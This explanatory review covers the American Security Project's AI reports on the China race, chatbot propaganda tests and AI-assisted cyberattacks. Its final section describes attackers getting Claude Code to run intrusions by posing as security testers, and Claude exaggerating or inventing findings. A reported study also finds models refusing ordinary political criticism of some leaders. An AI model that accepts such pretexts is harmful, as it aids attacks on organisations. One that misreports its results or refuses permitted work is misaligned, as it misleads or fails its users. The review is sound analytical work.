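# The American Security Project's reports on artificial intelligence and national security

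## The organization and its argument about the AI race with China

The American Security Project (ASP) is a small nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies threats to the United States and looks for proposals that both parties can support. Senators John Kerry, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, founded it in 2006. Kerry later served as President Obama's secretary of state and Hagel as his secretary of defense. ASP works on climate change, energy, nuclear weapons and military readiness, including obesity in the armed forces. Since January 2025 most of its work on AI has come from a programme called AI Imperative 2030, which argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. ASP says China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030.

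Some terms recur in the programme's reports. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. An AI agent carries out a series of actions on a computer with little or no human direction. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, finance and communications. "Cloud of War", the American Security Project's report on AI tools for cyberattack, limits the term to functions whose failure would seriously harm American security, the economy or public health and safety. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the federal agency that helps government offices and companies defend critical infrastructure.

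### The programme and who pays for it

The American Security Project (ASP) described its plans in a press release, *ASP Launching “AI Imperative 2030” Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Competition with China*. The programme would bring together national security figures, promote policies that extend the American lead in AI, and counter Russia as well as China. ASP had already written about Chinese technology strategy in a 2023 report, "Code War".

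On December 19, 2024, ASP named Courtney Manning the first director of AI Imperative 2030 (American Security Project, *Courtney Manning Appointed As Inaugural Director of ASP's AI Imperative 2030*, 2024). Manning had joined ASP in 2023 and led its research on military recruiting and on competition with China. The senior advisor is David Wade, an ASP board member who was Kerry's chief of staff at the State Department.

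The December announcement also included plans for a council of people from several fields, led by Manning. It would identify the main AI threats to national security and write recommendations on trade, taxes and tariffs for federal commissions and task forces. By December 2025, a year later, ASP had not announced any members, and its web page for the council, *AI National Security Council*, still had a one-line description and the words "coming soon". It is unclear whether the council has met since.

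OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, helps fund the programme. Politico reported its backing in October 2024, before the programme had a director. An ASP spokesperson confirmed it around the time of the January 2025 inauguration, in a statement to Fox News Digital for a story that also ran in Mammoth Times as *Sam Altman's OpenAI backing initiative headed by several anti-Trump staff*. The spokesperson called OpenAI "one of many donors" and said that ASP kept a balance of opinions by consulting independent experts, including former officials of the first Trump administration. The spokesperson did not name the programme's other donors or give any amounts. For its other work, ASP has received grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York and, for a climate campaign, $500,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation.

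OpenAI's spokesperson told Fox that America "has to win the AI race", and ASP described its primary objective to the same reporters in almost the same words. On January 14, 2025, the American Security Project (2025) sponsored a Politico event on the new administration, where Manning spoke and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was a panelist. There is no evidence that OpenAI shaped any finding, and some of Manning's recommendations would move federal money away from the largest technology firms. Still, OpenAI develops advanced AI, so it has obvious reasons to fund a group that argues the country must win a race to build it.

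### From commercial AI to an arms race

ASP argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion turns commercial AI into military power, making the contest with China an arms race. It also argues that incentives drive innovation while controls only deter, so Washington should impose controls to protect national security rather than to promote economic growth.

The programme's first report, *China's AI Surge* (Manning, 2025), came out on the day of the Politico event. It describes the two countries as locked in a technological arms race and concludes that the United States must lead, or authoritarian governments will dominate how the world develops and uses AI. The report's subtitle, "The New Sputnik Moment", refers to the satellite whose launch in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in space. Wade developed the comparison in an op-ed for The Hill, *American AI has reached its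 Sputnik moment*. He likened Sputnik to a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek that was supposedly on par with American technology and would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to military development. If it works as ASP describes, an advance by a Chinese company or its foreign partner soon reaches the Chinese armed forces. Wade writes that the Soviet Union used the same kind of fusion to build its own atomic bomb within five years. He also thinks the Chinese state can improve its models faster because it tests face, voice and ethnic recognition on a population that cannot refuse. According to Manning, China's military goal is to overtake the United States in the next generation of warfare by 2035.

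The organization extends its argument to an arms race in the first issue of the programme's quarterly newsletter, "AI Arms Race", dated May 2, 2025. In *Why Is AI a National Security Imperative?*, Manning (2025) writes that if China surpassed the United States in computing power, energy, AI hardware and software, and weapons, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could overcome American and allied defenses, compromise critical infrastructure and tilt the world toward authoritarianism.

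ASP has better evidence for what China intends than for what it has achieved. Wade counts 230 Chinese large language models, but this count doesn't measure their quality. Manning points to China's lead in AI patents, research papers and public investment as a share of the economy, and to a technology tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The tracker shows China leading in 24 technologies with a high risk of monopoly, including every one with defense applications. But it counts highly cited research papers, and a country can lead in drone research for years before it fields better drones.

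Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* partly supports ASP's account. It reports that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense, which fits the claim about fusion. It puts China's best models at least several months behind the American ones. It also finds that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The two countries can still threaten each other with AI, but "race" is a loose description if they want different things from it.

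### Incentives and controls

*Targeted and Precise?*, a brief the American Security Project (ASP) published on April 10, 2025, finds that investment in infrastructure and the spread of American AI serve US goals far better than industrial controls do. ASP uses that term for government interventions in industry and trade, such as tariffs, export controls, domestic rules and conditions on subsidies.

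Manning makes the full argument in a chapter of *Future-Proofing U.S. Technology* (2025), a collection from the New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank. The chapter and the brief came out in the same month with nearly the same title, and are probably versions of one text. Manning reviews published material, including economic studies, business surveys, government statistics and law. The review contains no new data, no stated rule for choosing studies, and no direct comparison of the effects of incentives and controls on AI.

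Manning sets four tests for industrial policy. It should bring the nation the highest return on its investment, direct the benefits to the public, keep adversaries from exploiting the results, and further US foreign policy. Controls serve some of these ends. Manning writes that new technologies, left alone, tend to serve wealthy investors over unmet social needs, and that export controls keep military technology out of hostile hands, but controls cause problems when they become broad.

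Tariffs are the main example. Manning cites a Harvard Kennedy School study of US companies that tariffs affected in 2018 and 2019. Most of them shrank or moved operations to Latin America or the Indo-Pacific instead of investing in American facilities. China's C919 airliner, a $70 billion public project, similarly fell almost ten years behind schedule after planners cut out foreign influence in 2008. Vague rules also put off investors. In a 2023 survey, nearly 60 percent of US information technology businesses had considered closing or shrinking their Chinese operations because key definitions in Chinese regulations were unclear. Manning expects broad American rules to have the same effect, because the US government lacks the structure and staff to enforce them.

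Rules can also entrench large companies, which absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones and sometimes help to draft the requirements. The government then depends on a few suppliers, and one weakness can expose many agencies at once. Manning's illustration is the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders entered federal agencies through shared software. (The chapter dates the hack to 2023; it came to light in December 2020.)

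Five recommendations follow:

- Spread federal investment over many competing firms in small bets, even at the price of lower short-term returns, and put demanding conditions only on the largest.
- Help American technology to spread abroad, through trade and infrastructure programmes that give developing countries an alternative to China's.
- Keep restrictions on military and some dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), but make other trade controls few, narrow and temporary.
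- Build technical expertise inside government, and pay for open data and software that anyone can use.
- Act against Chinese trade practices through allies and bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and not alone.

The American Security Project has followed up the second of these with an interactive map of the American, Chinese and international groups that build cloud computing systems for more than 160 foreign governments.

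The chapter supports its argument against broad tariffs with many cases, but it offers much less evidence on AI. Its evidence concerns batteries, airliners, gas exports and general trade, and none of it measures whether AI development slows when a government requires developers to test their models or report accidents. The evidence on incentives is mixed. Manning cites an International Monetary Fund finding that some 5,400 Chinese subsidy policies had insignificant effects on later exports, and he doubts that the industries Washington now subsidizes would survive without the money. Both points are hard to reconcile with the newsletter's statement that "only incentives drive innovation", although Manning adds there that excessive subsidies and tax breaks distort markets.

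The final step, that only national security can justify controls, is meant to keep them few, but it may not rule out many. Manning observes in the chapter that governments already defend industrial policies on security grounds, partly because the law requires it and partly because it wins votes, and that the claims grow with the policies. Once AI as a whole counts as an arms race, nearly any control on it can pass as a security measure. The chapter's narrower test, to intervene only where a technology has "significant and understood military applications", would rule out more.

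### The claim that China neglects safety

The newsletter also contains ASP's plainest statement on AI safety. Manning writes that Chinese firms lag far behind American ones and show little or no regard for the safeguards that prevent catastrophic failures. China has no equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that then tested advanced models, or of its consortium of companies and researchers. Unlike American officials, Chinese officials do not have to fear being voted out after a disaster.

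Manning's claim about institutions was already doubtful at the time. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Because the association is a network of existing bodies rather than a government testing office, Manning could fairly have said that China had "no close equivalent." Within weeks of the claim, in June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name and putting more weight on standards and competitiveness, though the center still tests models.

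The newsletter's figures on companies concern privacy. Manning mentions more than 1,500 privacy lawsuits against TikTok, and thousands of terabytes of user data from WeChat and DeepSeek that feed Chinese surveillance. Neither figure shows how a Chinese developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. ASP's later review of thirty AI companies in the two countries, "The AI Threat Transparency Gap", is more relevant. It found that American firms report risks, threats and harms far more openly than Chinese ones. This partly supports the claim about companies' conduct, because openness lets outsiders check a company's safeguards. However, a company may have safeguards that it does not publish, and those it describes at length may still fail.

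This also matters for the argument about regulation, because if China leaves its AI companies alone, every American rule looks like a handicap. An essay in Lawfare rejects as a fallacy the idea that domestic regulation holds the United States back, and traces it to a common belief in Washington that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its own industry. Manning takes a milder position than the one the essay criticizes, granting in the newsletter that some AI regulation is necessary but not specifying which rules.

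### Whether arms-race language adds to the danger

Critics often object that talk of an arms race helps cause one. Each government hears that the other is racing, so it hurries, drops precautions and stops cooperating, which the other takes as proof of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan for AI. The outlet reports evidence that the race story misrepresents China's priorities, and that it is doing "real damage" to debates on AI governance in both countries and to cooperation between them.

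Manning had made much the same objection in the New Lines chapter, warning that rising talk of the Chinese threat could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in which policies meant to deter Chinese aggression provoke it. Manning's examples were the trade war that began in 2018, in which Beijing retaliated instead of giving way, and near-collisions in the Taiwan Strait. Manning also faulted Washington for treating China as a military adversary rather than an economic competitor. Yet ten pages earlier, Manning had advised Washington to present the competition as "an ideological war", because voters care more about democracy and Taiwan than about technology. Weeks later, in the newsletter, Manning found the economic label inadequate and described an arms race, with visionaries and humanitarians on one side and CCP functionaries on the other.

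Manning's reply to the objection has to be pieced together from both texts. Manning argues that the danger exists whatever anyone calls it. The ideological picture may be "conceptual", but the Chinese military buildup is real, and if the United States holds back, the future may belong to people who do not believe in restraint. Manning also suggests ways out of the race. Washington should restrict dual-use technology while seeking new partnerships in clean energy, agriculture and beverages, where cooperation carries little military risk.

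This answers critics who think the threat is invented. It is a weaker answer to those who think the threat is real but the language makes it worse, which was Manning's own worry in April. The exits also leave out AI itself. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) urged the two presidents to put the threat of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) at the top of the agenda for their coming meeting.

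### Military uses of AI

The chapter and the newsletter treat military AI mostly as a Chinese threat to the United States. Manning's New Lines Institute chapter lists autonomous drones, cyber weapons and advanced missiles as the fields in which a Chinese lead would shift the balance of power. Neither text takes a position on how much autonomy American weapons should have, or on AI in the command of nuclear forces. By June 2026 ASP was also writing about American use of AI. *Securing the Stack* (2026), its report on protecting AI data centers, opens by stating that AI systems that act without human oversight are spreading rapidly through US government, defense and infrastructure.

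Some critics see the harm of racing in that spread. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the race has shifted the level of risk that governments accept, and so weakened engineering rules under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe and insecure for military use. It contends that dropping basic safety checks endangers a country's own soldiers as well as civilians. ASP's early texts leave out this possibility because they place the danger of careless AI almost entirely in China.

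## The 2025 test of chatbots for Chinese government propaganda

In June 2025, the American Security Project (ASP) asked five popular chatbots about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) treats as sensitive. *Evidence of CCP Censorship, Propaganda in U.S. LLM Responses* (2025), published on June 25 as a "Sentinel Brief" of AI Imperative 2030, concludes that chatbots in the United States repeat CCP propaganda on certain topics in both English and Chinese. Later research supports the claim about Chinese, but there is much less evidence for the claim about English. ASP did not test its explanation for why chatbots repeat propaganda in either language.

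### How ASP ran the test

The five chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's R1, the only Chinese one. ASP questioned each in English and Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, according to AI News' *Major AI chatbots parrot CCP propaganda* (2025). The subjects included the 1989 killings in Beijing, the origin of COVID-19, Hong Kong's freedoms, China's territorial claims and its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region.

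iHLS's *AI Models Unintentionally Amplify Chinese State Narratives, New Report Finds* describes the questions as short, neutral, and given without context. ASP sent them through virtual private networks in three American cities, so the chatbots handled them as questions from users in the United States. AI News quotes one prompt, "What happened on June 4, 1989?" Neither outlet reports the number of prompts, the versions of the American models, or the rule ASP used to judge answers.

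### What the chatbots answered

On the night of June 3 to 4, 1989, Chinese troops fired on protesters and bystanders in Beijing, killing hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. ASP's prompt gave only the date. In English, every chatbot except DeepSeek replied with "The Tiananmen Square Massacre". ASP still faulted most of these answers for describing a "crackdown" or "suppression" of protests without identifying the killers or the dead. Only Grok stated that the military killed unarmed civilians.

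In Chinese, only ChatGPT used the word "massacre". Copilot and DeepSeek used "The June 4th Incident", a term that ASP associates with the CCP. Copilot's answer mentions that students and citizens demanded political reform and action against corruption, and that the government eventually used force to clear the area, but it omits the deaths.

The chatbots' answers on other subjects differed between the languages in a similar way. Asked in English where COVID-19 came from, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok described the widely accepted theory that the virus jumped from animals at a market in Wuhan, and mentioned a possible laboratory leak. DeepSeek and Copilot called the evidence inconclusive and mentioned neither explanation. In Chinese, all five called the origin an unsolved mystery or a natural spillover, and Gemini added that the United States and France had found positive tests before Wuhan did.

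Gemini wrote in English that the authorities had severely curtailed political and civil liberties in Hong Kong. In Chinese, Gemini praised the city's economic freedom and Copilot offered travel tips. When ASP asked in Chinese whether the CCP oppresses the Uyghurs, Copilot replied that international opinion differs. Copilot and DeepSeek linked Chinese policy in Xinjiang to security and social stability, and sent users to Chinese state websites.

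ASP found that every chatbot sometimes gave answers in line with CCP censorship or bias. It judged Copilot more likely than the other American chatbots to present propaganda as authoritative or as equal to accurate information. Grok's answers were generally the most critical of the Chinese government's account.

### How well the method supports the findings

Some of these judgments are easy to accept. For example, Chinese officials have used early test results from abroad to suggest that the pandemic began elsewhere, and Gemini repeated that suggestion only in Chinese. Others depend on what counts as neutral wording. "June 4th Incident" is a common Chinese name for the event, and people who condemn the killings use it too. Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025) describes a small test that a survivor of the massacre and a younger scholar ran the same month.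 They asked for an account of the "1989 Tiananmen Incident", and ChatGPT and Grok both gave accounts that matched the survivor's experience.

The COVID-19 result has a similar problem. Three chatbots had presented natural spillover in English as the most widely accepted theory, so it is odd to count the same theory as propaganda in Chinese. Copilot may have given travel tips because it misread the prompt, since the Chinese term for independent travel contains the word for freedom.

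NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, avoids part of this difficulty by counting how often chatbots repeat specific false claims. It treats slanted but accurate wording separately. ASP's approach can catch omissions and euphemisms that a count of false claims would miss, but it needs a written standard that another reader could apply.

AI News and iHLS also mention no repeated runs, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. They mention no comparison prompts about other governments, which would show whether a chatbot that writes of a "crackdown" in Beijing is just as mild about killings elsewhere. Nor do they describe blind scoring, in which the judges do not know which chatbot wrote an answer. ChatGPT did well on the Tiananmen question in Chinese, and blind scoring would have removed any doubt about whether OpenAI's funding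 of the programme influenced the judges.

The ranking of the chatbots is the least reliable finding because a few unusual answers could change it. The gap between English and Chinese answers is more reliable because it appeared across several subjects and chatbots, and other researchers have found it with better methods.

### The cause that ASP proposes

According to ASP, censors remove criticism of the CCP from the Chinese-language web, while state media publish approved accounts in large quantities. In a practice called astroturfing, CCP agents also pose as foreign citizens and organizations and post in many languages. State media then spread those posts further. Developers train their models on text from the web. A model learns to predict which words are likely to follow others, so phrases that are common in web text about a subject tend to appear in its answers. Developers can correct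 some of this with later training, but they have to keep doing so as new propaganda appears.

ASP also attributes Copilot's answers to Microsoft's business in China. Microsoft runs five data centers in mainland China, where the law requires chatbots to "uphold core socialist values", and ASP argues that the company must comply to keep its market access. ASP describes Microsoft's censorship tools there as more robust than those of its Chinese competitors. But ASP questioned Copilot as an American user would, and rules for Microsoft's Chinese services do not necessarily affect answers given in the United States.

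ASP recorded only the chatbots' answers and did not examine any training data, retrain a model, or compare answers with and without web search. Training data alone also does not easily explain why Copilot, which ran largely on OpenAI's models, did much worse than ChatGPT in Chinese. Microsoft's search engine, filters or instructions to the model could account for the difference.

### Evidence on state media in training data

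*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in May 2026, provides stronger evidence for ASP's explanation. It tests the links between state media and chatbots' answers one at a time. The researchers submitted the paper in October 2024, eight months before ASP's brief.

Researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites,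 which fits ASP's account of state text spreading across the web.

This does not show that CCP agents spread the text by posing as foreigners. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) came closer to showing this in April 2026. It reported that Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for training models, contained material from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites that pose as independent news outlets.

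OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the output of the companies' models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese-language web. The training data therefore probably included the state texts.

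To test cause and effect, the researchers then trained Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favorable answer about the Chinese government than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or random Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called China a democracy. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the experiment may overstate the effect in commercial models, because recently added text influences a model more.

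To test commercial chatbots, the researchers compared answers to prompts in different languages, as ASP had. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt language each answer came from, chose the one more favorable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

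This design includes blind scoring and comparison prompts, which press accounts of ASP's test do not mention. It also does not need a definition of neutral wording, because the assistants only had to rank two answers. However, it cannot show that the English answers are biased, because they are the baseline.

Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in that language than in English. The researchers think governments have so far influenced models indirectly and unintentionally, as a side effect of controlling the media at home. ASP's account emphasizes deliberate disinformation more.

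### Web search, refusals and Chinese-built models

State propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or through the web searches that many chatbots run before they reply. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, examines the sources that chatbots cite. FDD researcher Leah Siskind presented the results at an event in March, recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). She said that 52 percent of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited state-aligned propaganda sources. (AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the figure as 57 percent.) Siskind attributed this to many newspapers blocking AI companies' software or charging for access, while state media are free.

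A chatbot can cite a source without adopting its view, so the FDD figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda. At the same event, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described a test of four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. About one in five answers cited Russian state media. That share rose as the questions became more biased but varied little with the language of the question. The gap ASP found between languages may therefore not hold for every government or every measure of influence.

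Chatbots can also refuse to answer because of rules they associate with a country, a problem that better news sources would do little to fix. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten models with requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Other models' stated reasoning for some refusals cited local laws against criticizing rulers.

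DeepSeek is a separate case because Chinese law governs how its developer trains it. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, tested models from ten companies, all Chinese-built or derived from Chinese models. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues report that no model was completely free of official guidance, even after developers had tried to remove it. They also found slanted answers that appeared only in English. They argue that simple tests on notorious subjects such as Tiananmen miss much of this, because a model may mix accurate facts with a selective account of religion, culture or China's reputation.

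A Taiwan test adds to the case for treating DeepSeek separately. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was more biased toward Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what the paper says training data alone would predict. Deliberate training for foreign audiences is one possible reason, but the study could not confirm it.

American chatbots can repeat Chinese government falsehoods in English, but the evidence is mixed and does not suggest that they usually do. NewsGuard found that eight of 11 chatbots repeated false claims more often in Mandarin, but ChatGPT and Gemini did worse in English. Even ChatGPT, the best performer, gave false information 13 percent of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote from recent false narratives spread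 by China, Iran and Russia. Huo reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Whether newer models still do this

The models in the Nature study were old by the time it appeared, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer ones. *Model Audit*, part of the study's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers asked each one 828 political questions in both languages, and a panel of six AI models judged the answers. Every model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

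The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro only because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China. The researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, a co-author who built the website, reports that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese than older ones were. They also complete state-media phrases at much higher rates, so the problem that ASP described in 2025 persists in newer models.

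### Recommendations and reception

ASP mainly recommended expanding access to reliable and verifiably true training data, which it called an "urgent necessity". It warned that Western developers might otherwise be unable to prevent the effects of AI that favors an adversary's point of view. It also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if such systems were entrusted with military or political decisions. The test's prompts about history and human rights provide no evidence of how a model would make those decisions.

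Waight and colleagues also want developers to pay more attention to the training data they collect and to be more open about it. Better data would address the influence the researchers found, but it would not stop a chatbot from citing state media that it finds through a search. Bodnar proposed that AI companies rank known state sites lower or label them, without blocking them. Both remedies require someone to decide which sources are reliable, and Bodnar declined to say who that should be.

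News outlets covered the brief within days, including NTD in *Researchers Say AI Chatbots Parrot CCP Propaganda* (2025). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, used the brief as the basis for Incident 1188, *Multiple LLMs Reportedly Generated Responses Aligning with Purported CCP Censorship and Propaganda*. The entry names all five developers, but it records an allegation without confirming it. Neither AI News nor iHLS reports a reply from any of the companies.

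It is unclear whether Congress or any agency used the brief. The State and Commerce Departments were already running a similar test, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), published two weeks later. They used a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to measure how closely models followed Beijing's positions. The departments tested Chinese models, while ASP was mainly concerned with American ones.

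## The 2025 report on AI tools for cyberattack

In October 2025, the American Security Project (ASP) published a report on hacking tools that use AI, with Manning as lead researcher. *Cloud of War* argues that AI agents make critical infrastructure easier to attack, but that operators can keep the advantage if they adopt AI defenses quickly. Later events support many of the report's claims about attackers. However, its central evidence, a download count, is weak, and several expert groups now expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders.

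### Why ASP expects more attacks

Operators of power plants and hospitals once relied on fences and guards, and later on firewalls around a single network. Many now spread their data and operations across their own servers, outside suppliers and the cloud (computing power and storage rented over the internet). The cloud saves money, even for small rural operators, but every new account, service or device gives attackers another possible way in. One supplier may host hundreds of organizations, so a single break-in can spread. ASP cites Verizon's finding that nearly 30 percent of breaches in 2024 began in external cloud networks, up from 8 percent in 2022.

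AI reduces the skill an attack requires. Language models can write convincing scam messages in more than 35 languages. According to ASP, Chinese state hackers have used models such as DeepSeek to impersonate people ranging from Secretary of State Marco Rubio to junior staff at small utilities. ASP worries more about AI agents, which can explore a network, change its settings and avoid detection without further instructions. Attackers can run these agents on rented cloud servers, so they don't need their own powerful computers.

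Defenders can use the same technology, and ASP thinks infrastructure operators have an advantage over attackers because they have far more energy and computing power for constant monitoring. It cites IBM research that AI defenses shorten a breach by 80 days on average and save about $1.9 million. But ASP says operators often cannot update the software that controls industrial equipment without shutting down vital systems, and that overlapping federal rules take up their security staff's time.

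### The download count

For its own research, ASP searched the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software. The researchers evaluated more than 678,000 packages, according to its press release, *ASP AI Imperative 2030 'Cloud of War' Highlights Need for Defensive AI* (2025). They counted 21.4 million downloads of AI-assisted offensive tools from March to September 2025. More than 12 million of these were for packages openly advertised for use against other people's systems.

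ASP compared these downloads with figures from AV Atlas, a firm that monitors malware shared online. Monthly downloads of the AI tools rose from 2.6 million to 3.9 million, while monthly shares of conventional malware fell from 11 million to 6.5 million. The number of AI tool downloads per 100 malware shares therefore rose from about 24 to 60. If malware sharing had stayed at 11 million, it would have risen only to 35, so more than half of the increase came from the drop in malware sharing.

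*Cloud of War* presents this as a sign that AI tools may be partly replacing traditional malware, but the two figures measure different things. A download is recorded when a computer fetches a package from PyPI, and a share when a malicious file appears somewhere AV Atlas is monitoring. Criminals may also have moved their malware to private channels, which would lower the number of shares even if they kept using the same tools.

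Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a package. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, part of Python's official documentation, calls them "highly inaccurate". Scripts can inflate them, and copies saved on users' computers can lower them. According to PyPI Stats, a website that publishes the counts, they include downloads by automated systems that build and test software, and these are hard to separate out. Some organizations also keep mirrors, full copies of the repository that download every new package and version. Mirrors probably inflate the counts of less common packages most, and these likely include many specialized hacking tools.

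The sample query in the official guide returns 26 million downloads in 30 days for one popular tool that programmers use to test ordinary code. ASP counted fewer downloads than that for its whole category in six months.

ASP acknowledges that security professionals often use these tools legitimately, to look for flaws in software they are defending. Even the 12 million downloads are not all evidence of crime, because companies hire testers to attack systems that the testers do not own. The count also does not show who downloaded a tool or whether they used it, so it cannot support ASP's opening claim that AI agents are "rapidly becoming the tool of choice" for state-sponsored attackers.

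ASP calls its findings preliminary, but also "highly conservative" because it left out other sources of tools, such as GitHub and private chat groups. Leaving these out would make the total too low, but automated downloads and downloads by legitimate testers would make it too high as a measure of criminal use. The growth rate of almost 50 percent is more useful than the total, since errors that stay constant do not affect it. But ASP does not compare it with the growth of PyPI downloads in general, so some of the increase may be unrelated to hacking.

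### Figures from other sources

ASP also states that AI malware agents drove an estimated 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2024. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up an organization's data and demand payment. The figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues that the MIT Sloan School of Management published in April 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells security products.

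TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed it. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how attacks had been classified as involving AI, and some of the malware in the paper had been inactive for years. Beaumont, who responds to such attacks professionally, argued that most incidents still begin with stolen passwords or with devices that nobody has updated. ASP could not have known about the withdrawal, which came after its report, but the claim no longer has a usable source.

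Some other figures cannot be right as ASP printed them:

- ASP writes that AI agents can reduce hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce, by "over 2700%". Nothing can fall by more than 100 percent.
- It reports that utilities faced 234 percent more cyberattacks in 2024 than in 2025. This would be a steep decline, but ASP presents it as an increase. Its source dates from October 2024, so the comparison was probably with 2023.
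- It reports that the time attackers take to exploit a new flaw fell to five days in 2025, and cites a document from April 2024.

These errors do not undermine the main argument, but readers should check the report's statistics before they reuse them.

### How state hackers have used AI agents

Better evidence for ASP's warning appeared a month after the report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

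The case supports ASP's view that attackers don't need specially built software, because the group relied mostly on freely available security tools. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, which shows how hard it is to tell attackers from testers. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results.

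Manning and Julia Nesheiwat, a former White House homeland security advisor, open *Not Science Fiction*, an article on ASP's website, with the case. They write that the hackers attacked networks in "thirty countries" and that a human entered the loop "only once". Anthropic had reported about 30 organizations, not countries, and said that humans gave approval before the AI exploited a flaw, before it used stolen passwords to go further into a network, and before it took data out. They also call the operation a "cyber bombing of critical infrastructure", but Anthropic described espionage and reported no destruction.

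In the article, Nesheiwat and Manning also write that people have downloaded "AI malware agents" more than 21 million times. The figure comes from ASP's report, but the total there included tools that legitimate testers use.

Newer evidence suggests that the Chinese operation was not an isolated case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that state-backed hackers and criminals increasingly used AI to carry out large parts of an attack while people supervised. One Russian-aligned espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organizations. ASP's prediction was close to Anthropic's conclusion, reported by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once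 had over lone criminals.

Most of this evidence comes from one company, which sees only how people misuse its own models and also sells AI to defenders. Even so, records of actual attacks are much better evidence than downloads. They support the claim that state hackers now use AI agents, but they don't show what share of attacks involve these agents.

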